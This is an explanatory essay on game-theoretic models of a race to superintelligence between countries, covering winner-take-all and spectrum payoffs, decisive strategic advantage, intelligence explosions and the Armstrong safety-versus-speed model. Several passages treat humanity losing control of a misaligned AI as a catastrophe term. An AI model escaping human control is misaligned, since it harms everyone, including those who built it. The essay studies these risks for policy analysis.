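# Winner-take-all and spectrum models of the payoff from reaching superintelligence first

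## What does a country get for reaching superintelligence first?

In a race to superintelligence, countries or companies compete to be the first to build AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Arguments about how to behave in such a race rest on simplified, often mathematical models of what each side stands to gain or lose. In a winner-take-all model, the first country to reach superintelligence gets all or nearly all of the gain, and the others get nothing or suffer harm. In a spectrum model, being first can lead to anything from catastrophe to great benefit, and the loser may share in either. "Winner-take-all" is a familiar phrase in economics, but "spectrum model" is a descriptive label rather than an established term.

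The choice between the winner-take-all and spectrum models affects policy debate. A government that expects second place to mean subjugation has a reason to hurry, even at some danger to itself, while one that thinks a botched victory could destroy both sides has to ask whether winning is worthwhile. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) disputes a social media post from the same year in which Hunter Ash wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

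*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the benefits of winning the race as influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. Some writers expect the winner to also gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, but others dispute whether a lead in AI would grow into dominance.

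### Superintelligence and AGI

Several of the best-known models concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. AGI is less capable than superintelligence, so the payoff from reaching it may be smaller. Authors also define the two terms differently. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write about superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of when a moratorium would suit a country's own interests, and concede that the term has no agreed definition. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) uses "AGI" for a system that significantly surpasses human performance across all economically relevant domains, which is effectively superintelligence. By contrast, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by two members of the US Congress, Sanders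 and Casar, applies "superintelligence" to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

When American officials talk of leading the world in "Super Intelligence", they may mean leading it in AI of any kind. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The order gave the new phrase the old legal meaning of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

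### Payoffs and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order, because players often have to choose between gambles. Game theorists value a gamble by calculating its expected payoff, which means multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care most about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would do better by going to the other shop alone. The concept identifies stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the players will reach, and a stable outcome can be bad for everyone.

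The best-known example of a bad one is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The numbers below come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on how powerful AI systems and their owners might come into conflict. Here the numbers apply to two countries, A and B, that can each hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

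**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. A promise to hold back does not help unless something outside the game enforces it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise even if it trusted the other to keep it.

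The stag hunt, or trust game, takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a rabbit alone. Clifton gives it these payoffs:

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back as well (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B races, A prefers to race (1 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and mutual restraint is better for both countries.

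Clifton separates two motives that can push a player away from cooperation. Greed is what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back, and fear is the loss it avoids by racing when its rival races too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, greed and fear both equal 1. In the stag hunt, fear is still 1 but greed is −1, so a country races only because it expects its rival to. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice once a country thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspection or open communication can supply that confidence in a stag hunt, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice however confident a country is that its rival will hold back.

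### Four payoffs and one probability

Nothing in those tables is specific to AI. Whether a real race resembles one game or the other depends on what winning, losing and disaster are worth, and four payoffs, adapted from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, cover the cases:

- W is what a country gets from a safe win, in which it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it.
- L is what a country gets when its rival wins safely. L can be positive, if the benefits spread, or negative, if the winner uses its position against the loser.
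- −D is what a country gets from a shared catastrophe, a disaster such as loss of control over the AI that harms winner and loser alike. D itself is a positive number.
- 0 is what each country gets if no one builds superintelligence.

The letter p stands for the probability that the winner's AI causes catastrophe. Before anyone knows how the AI will behave, first place has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, and second place has (1 − p)L − pD. The difference W − L is the winner's advantage: how much more the first mover gets than the loser when no catastrophe happens. (Roussel and colleagues use the letter W for the winner's advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, so their formulas need translating.)

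Many models leave out the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. In the RAND model, exactly one country always develops AGI. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, somebody wins even when both sides pause, but later and safely. Restraint in those models means a careful race, and two evenly matched countries that agree to it can each expect the average of W and L. In the essay's model, restraint means that nobody builds, and each side gets 0. If W is 10 and L is 5, a careful race is worth 7.5 to each country and abstention is worth 0. If W is 10 and L is −10, both are worth 0. People can therefore disagree about whether rivals would accept "a pause" because they have different kinds of pause in mind.

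### How the gain is divided, and how good the result is

The debate often merges the question of how much better off the winner is than the loser with the question of how good or bad the result is for everyone taken together. The expected gap between first and second place is (1 − p)(W − L), which does not depend on D. The average expected payoff of the two countries is (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD, where the D term can easily be the largest.

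| | Shared catastrophe cannot happen (p = 0) | Shared catastrophe can happen (p above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **The winner gets nearly all of the gain** | One country prospers, and the other gets nothing or falls under its power | One country prospers at the other's expense, or both are ruined |
| **Both countries gain** | The winner does best, and the loser benefits by adopting the technology | Both countries prosper to different degrees, or both are ruined |

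Winner-take-all models describe the top row, and spectrum models belong in the right-hand column, where results range from ruin to prosperity. The two overlap in the top right cell, so they are not strict opposites.

As an example of that cell, let W be 10, L be −10, D be 100 and p be 10%, so the loser loses as much as the winner gains. First place has an expected payoff of 9 − 10 = −1, and second place has −9 − 10 = −19. Winning is far better than losing, but still worse than if nobody builds superintelligence. If the benefits spread, so that L rises to 5, second place improves to −5.5 while first place stays at −1. First place's payoff improves only if p falls, D shrinks or W grows.

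Two published models count catastrophe separately from losing the race. Tan sets the loser's share of the prize close to zero and has both players bear the full loss from ruin. Roussel and colleagues vary the winner's advantage from 0 to 1, where 1 is "winner-takes-all", and assign catastrophe a separate loss that may exceed the whole value of a safe win. They rightly argue that without this separate loss, a model would count an uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination to a rival.

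The early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that limit. A team gets 1 for its own safe success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e for a rival's safe success. Here e is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 (a rival's safe success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster). Some people may feel full enmity toward an adversary. But an analyst who sets e at 1 because the loser would get nothing has also assumed, perhaps without meaning to, that getting nothing is as bad as a disaster.

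### Speed, risk and who bears the harm

To predict how a race will go, a model must specify both the four payoffs and how much speed raises the odds of winning. If speed raises those odds only slightly, even an enormous prize gives little reason to hurry. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally capable countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82% when technological uncertainty is low, and to about 68% when that uncertainty is doubled. The same prize therefore gives a country much less reason to race when nobody is sure what it takes to build the technology.

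A modeller must also decide how much speed raises the risk. Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% chance of catastrophe to a winner that raced and none to a winner that paused. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects expert opinion rather than a measured failure rate. Tan instead makes safety depend on time. The probability of a safe result is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is the rate at which that research reduces the risk. With very little research, catastrophe is almost certain. When λτ reaches 1, the chance of safety is about 63%, and doubling the research time raises it only to about 86%, so each further month of delay adds less safety. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* keeps the risk the same however many sides build. That suits a choice between building and not building, but it cannot represent a country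 that builds slowly in order to build safely.

Tan points out that economists usually assume the sponsor of a failed project in an ordinary research race loses no more than the money it put in. In the AI models above, a catastrophe harms everyone, including a country that never raced. Abraham and colleagues allow that the harm may be less even in reality, since one country might manage to push more of the risk onto others. That country would face a smaller D than its rival, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about whether to build the same technology.

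Most of the models also count only the winner's AI as a source of danger. The essay justifies this by assuming that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. Roussel and colleagues make the same simplification, but acknowledge that a country that has lost the race might keep building and that its own system could still fail. In that case p understates the danger, because a safe win would not end the risk.

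Finally, Roussel and colleagues treat a country as a single actor with one set of payoffs. This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable, but they note that an American administration is also playing a domestic game on a four-year electoral cycle. For a president, W may be the value of a win before the next election, and D may be a harm that comes after it.

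## Would the first country take everything?

Winner-take-all models need a reason why second place should be worth so little. The usual reason is that the first mover would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), meant the ability to take over the world. The argument that superintelligence would bring such an advantage has five steps:

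1. One country gets slightly ahead in AI.
2. Its AI becomes good enough to do AI research.
3. Its research speeds up, and the gap to its rivals widens.
4. The country turns the gap into new weapons or economic dominance.
5. It uses that power to stop anyone else from catching up.

Bostrom argued that a machine that reached superintelligence months before the next one might have time to block its competitors and form a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an independent digest of his essays. He expected this to bring a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues (2025) go further in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research,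 the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it becomes decisive.

The argument has five steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. The chance of dominance would be higher than that if a country could also achieve it another way, for example by building an overwhelming economic lead without automating AI research.

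### AI that does AI research

AI research is cognitive work, so an AI that could do it would help build its own successor, which would be an even better AI researcher. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that AI could design better chips and help manufacture more of them. They think the early stages may already be visible in the crucial role that coding agents now play in AI engineering.

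Whether the process runs away depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles an AI's capability, and each later round brings half as many doublings as the one before. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two doublings, so capability rises at most fourfold. If each round instead brings as many doublings as the last, growth continues until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity.

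In the philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner's argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. One reply is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and an AI that finds such algorithms could build a successor that finds more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, because the gains from algorithms may diminish too.

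In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the researcher Katja Grace asked why intelligence should explode when money grows at a steady rate, even though people also invest money to make more of it. One participant answered that using intelligence to redesign the mind that produces it is an entirely new field of investment. Modern economic growth feels steady to people living through it but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

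### A six-month lead at two speeds

The size of a lead in capability depends on the pace of progress as well as on how many months ahead the leader is. If two countries follow the same path and one is t months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(t/d) times the follower's, where d is the number of months capability takes to double. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable (2^0.5) if capability doubles every twelve months, and 64 times as capable (2^6) if it doubles every month.

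| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The six-month row is close to recent experience. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND model of competition over AGI, cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that improvements in AI software have been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. Eth and Davidson think that automating AI research could plausibly shorten this to one or two months, but that figure is an assumption because nobody has yet automated the research.

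The gap can also open suddenly. Suppose capability doubles every twelve months until AI can do AI research, and every month after that. The leader reaches this threshold with a 1.4-fold advantage. When the follower reaches it six months later, the leader has doubled six more times and is 64 times ahead. Both then double monthly, so the ratio stays at 64. If progress levels off ten doublings past the threshold, the leader stops ten months after crossing it, and the follower catches up six months later. The leader would have its full advantage for only four months, and would need to do something irreversible with it before the follower caught up.

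*The polarity problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI or several would end up in control, makes the same comparison in words. It argues that a single winner is likely if the first powerful AI gains power quickly relative to the delay before the next one arrives. Someone can therefore expect both gradual progress and dominance. Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue for that combination in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. In a "soft takeoff", AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, so a one-year lead would correspond to an industrial-era lead of 10 to 100 years. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the essay's key arguments was flawed, and offered an improved version.

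The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more sceptical in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter. He agreed that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He argued in part that a small team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest share of world output even after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. This argument is much weaker for countries. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would match all the others combined once it had grown threefold relative to them.

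### When a lead compounds and when it fades

In the worked example, the ratio stops rising as soon as the follower crosses the threshold. Sytsma's model looks for conditions under which it would keep rising. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc, and it tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (q) and in how widely they use it (u), both on a logarithmic scale. Leaving aside hardware limits and the initial head start, the two gaps change over time like this:

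- rate of change of q = λ₁q + βu
- rate of change of u = ρq + λ₂u

Here β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, for instance through the data and experience it gathers. ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. λ₁ and λ₂ describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative value means that imitation and diffusion shrink the gap. A positive λ₁ means that better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

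When both λs are negative, the lead compounds if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂ and fades if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, where progress stalls, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because βρ is 0.005 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.0625. In another, both λs are −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Here βρ is 0.81 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.04, so the lead compounds even though rivals imitate the technology and AI never improves itself. Hardware shortages can interrupt this compounding, but they can also strengthen it if the leader spends its extra income on data centres that the follower can't afford.

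Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mostly made the leader's dominance more extreme. When investment responded quickly to new opportunities, the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of all runs that produced a 100-fold gap. In more than a quarter of runs, the lead compounded but fell short of 100-fold, and in those runs the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

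These shares are not probabilities of dominance, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. Drawing evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 meant that about five in every eight runs began by assuming an intelligence explosion. The top of that range assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation by rivals. With recent progress at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, that gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.5. If none of the extra speed survived imitation, the result would be zero.

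Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, far longer than the months Bostrom had in mind. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of the cases with one. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour entirely and that its owners keep it under control, and it leaves out alliances.

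### How far ahead is far enough?

A lead may widen without becoming decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI passing through a series of capability levels. Progress may be continuous enough that no single step is decisive. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to imagine instead a level at which AI beats everything weaker, including AI from the level just below.

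How strong this objection is depends on how fast capability grows. If each level is one doubling, a 15-level gap requires a 15-year lead when capability doubles every year, but only a 15-month lead when it doubles every month. At the monthly pace, a six-month lead gives a gap of six levels. Nobody knows whether six would be enough, because that depends on which weapons and defences become possible at each level.

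The natural reply to the capability-step objection is therefore to appeal to an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires some person, company or state to stay in control of the leading AI, and that a very fast and competitive feedback loop makes losing control more likely. The speed that widens the winner's advantage would then also raise p, the probability of catastrophe. Amadori and colleagues accept this danger. In their model, a race ends with a winner, with humanity losing control of AI, or with a major war, so even if the leader's advantage can only grow, as they claim, it may not benefit any country.

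Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs in a two-country game to show how doubt about whether the first country would dominate affects a race. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as each country gets if both hold back, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. In Clifton's terms, greed has fallen to zero but fear is still 1. The game would become a stag hunt only if racing alone were worth less than mutual restraint.

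### Copying, theft and diffusion

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's work by reading published research, downloading open models, or using distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, therefore expects a lead at the frontier to be temporary, and cites reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its early 2025 success on data distilled from OpenAI's models. In *The Great AI Game* (2026), Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs notes that open models have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months, a pattern he compares to a rubber band. He adds that this holds only for now, because companies are trying harder to protect their best models. Rivals could not distil the leader's most capable AI if the leader kept it for internal use.

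Theft could still work in that case. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a project against the best-resourced state attackers. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company to level 4 or 5. In the worked example, a theft that left the follower one month behind instead of six would cut the leader's advantage from 64-fold to twofold.

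A stolen model is soon outdated, though, when capability doubles every month, so the thief would have to keep stealing or learn to improve the model itself. It would also need enough chips to run the model, which the theft would not provide. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. If both countries had the same automated researcher and devoted all of that computing power to it, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. The leader might also use its AI to improve its security, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it is not yet known whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

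How easily rivals can copy a breakthrough is one of the questions behind the eight possible "AI worlds" in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes one extreme, in which smaller powers never catch up because frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, computing power and money while also learning to improve themselves.

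A country could also decline to build frontier AI and concentrate on using it well. Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2025), in *The smart second mover*, recommend this strategy for Europe. They expect competition among similar models to drive down prices, so that much of the value goes to the firms that use AI. They compare Europe to the nineteenth-century United States and Germany, which were large enough to benefit from technology that Britain had developed first. They also acknowledge the danger of dependence. European hotels pay fees of up to 30% to a single booking platform, and telephone companies carry data for American technology firms that keep most of the profit. To avoid similar dependence on AI suppliers, European companies would need their own data and the ability to switch between suppliers.

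*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* gives a related reason for optimism, since the makers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains. In the payoff model, diffusion makes L positive and narrows the winner's advantage. But these arguments concern AI that works alongside human skills and is sold by its makers. A superintelligence could do much of the implementation work itself, and its owner might see more advantage in keeping it than in renting it out. The case for the second mover is therefore much stronger for today's AI than for superintelligence.

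### Turning capability into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, rejects the idea that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China:

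- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- greater influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

These mechanisms don't all favour the first mover. Growth could enrich both the leader and its trading partners, whereas new weapons help one side at the other's expense. Loss of control belongs with D, the harm from a shared catastrophe, because the country that built AGI first could also be the first victim. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, at home and abroad, which suggests that rapid automation could weaken a country politically as well as strengthen it. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, so it does not assume that the country in second place would stay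 behind.

Kahl argues that countries are competing in several races, over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards the world adopts, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which the United States stays ahead in the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper models around the world and builds AI into physical industry.

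Amadori and colleagues assume almost the opposite, that access to AI capabilities is the one factor that overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. The two views may describe different periods. A chatbot that writes better reports does little to help its owner build cars, but a superintelligence might design the factory, the robots and the supply chain. Amadori and colleagues say that if AI progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, a single factor no longer determines the outcome. Even once AI can automate that research, a country still has to build what the AI designs, and one with more factories and electricity could do so faster than one with better AI.

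A country can also have access to the technology without controlling it. Amadori and colleagues use the name "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of a medium-sized country that allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower wins. The superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war, and even then the ally would have no recourse if the superpower ignored its sovereignty. The ally might end up richer but entirely dependent on another government's goodwill, and a model that measures only income would leave out this loss of independence.

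### Overcoming a nuclear deterrent

A technological lead can decide a conventional war. In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition with stealth aircraft, guided weapons and better sensors defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

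Rendall and colleagues review ways a country might use AI to overcome an adversary's nuclear deterrent. AI could find the adversary's submarines and mobile launchers so that the attacker could destroy them, or it could make a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either method would have to work almost perfectly, because an attacker that destroyed 99% of an arsenal of 400 warheads would leave four, which could destroy four cities. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. AI could also help the defender by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy.

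The reply is that a superintelligence might defeat deterrence with methods that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about such methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions that deterrence would survive or that it would fail. The outcome also depends on how far behind the defender is. A country six months behind might have its own superintelligence to design countermeasures, which brings back the capability-step objection.

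Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that AI may not quickly turn into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. They wrote in 2025 that progress in robotics was comparatively slow, and faster progress would weaken that point. A leader in a hurry might rely on cyberattacks instead, since software does not need factories.

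A nuclear deterrent would protect a country only against conquest. It could not stop the leader from taking over export markets, setting technical standards or growing many times richer. The leader could therefore be far ahead without having a decisive strategic advantage. Second place would then mean relative poverty and lost influence, which are much milder than subjugation and a weaker reason to accept a high risk of catastrophe.

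### Keeping rivals from catching up

The last step requires the leader to act on its advantage before it disappears. The closest historical parallel is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not use force to stop the Soviet programme during those four years. Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a rapid series of atomic attacks could have given the United States world domination. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to an attack by taking the rest of Europe.

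A third participant suggested that the United States would probably have refused even a 50% chance of global supremacy if it came with a 50% chance of its own destruction. A government with a lead in AI would face a similar gamble, and might not know how strong its rival's hidden programmes were. CNAS warns that AGI may arrive gradually and be hard to observe, so a leader could fail to notice its advantage, or think it had one when it did not. Rivals could also act first, for example by sabotaging the leader's data centres.

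Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so. A country that could cripple its rivals might prefer to trade with them, or to share the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. The loser's payoff, L, therefore depends on the character of the winner's government as well as on the technology. Fear of losing can still be rational, because a rival's intentions may change after it has won, when nobody can hold it to its promises.

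### How large are current leads?

In January 2026, Kahl judged that American firms still produced the most capable models but had a narrower lead than it had once seemed. For many practical tasks, such as summarising documents or writing routine code, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was already marginal. In July 2026, Späth described open models catching up with the frontier within a few months, but this includes open models from any country, so it is only a rough guide to China's position. The sevenfold gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models, and harder to close by copying.

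A gap of a few months supports neither side of the argument about superintelligence. By the formula above, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. Comparisons of public models also miss anything companies keep private. And a gap that stayed small while humans did most of the research is weak evidence of what would happen if one country automated that research first.

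Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research would be more informative, but the threefold to sixfold acceleration in Sytsma's source is a scenario, not a measurement. The amount of code that AI writes is a poor substitute. If coding takes up half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast, because choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results still take as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the speed. To make research four times as fast, AI would have to shorten nearly every part of it.

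If the doubling time fell sharply at one company while its competitors' stayed the same, that would be evidence for a winner-take-all outcome. Outsiders can't easily see this because the companies hold much of the relevant data. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that frontier companies publish information on trends in the automation of AI research, and that Congress require them by law to be transparent about how they manage its risks.

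## How do rivals race when the winner takes most or all of the prize?

When second place is worth little, a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but this makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster. Many formal models of this trade-off don't represent time, so "speed" in them means whatever advantage a team gains by neglecting safety.

### The Armstrong model

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

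µ determines how far a team can make up for a lack of skill by skipping precautions. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest, and if µ is 5, it is worth only a fifth of that gap. A larger µ always lowers the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ. They suggest only steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little reward.

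A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is enmity. If the team and its rival both have safety level s, beating the rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. How teams respond depends on what they know.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI is now more likely to fail. Teams stop cutting when these two effects are equal, at s = µ/(en).

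**Private information.** If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it wins with probability (x/µ)^(n−1), the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable. Cutting safety by a small amount ε therefore lowers its expected payoff by ε times that probability, but also lets it overtake any rival that was slightly ahead. More capable teams use some of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together and makes overtaking easier. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), so more capable teams are safer.

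**Public information.** If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two teams matter. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

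The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all the possible winners:

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the formulas change when µ is large. With no information, the risk is zero once µ reaches en. With private information, the risk is (1 + e(n − 1))ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] once µ reaches 1 + e(n − 1). The last term of the public formula applies only when µ is greater than e.

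With µ set at 1, the formulas give these risks:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race leaves everyone worse off. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But either could then gain by cutting its precautions a little, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

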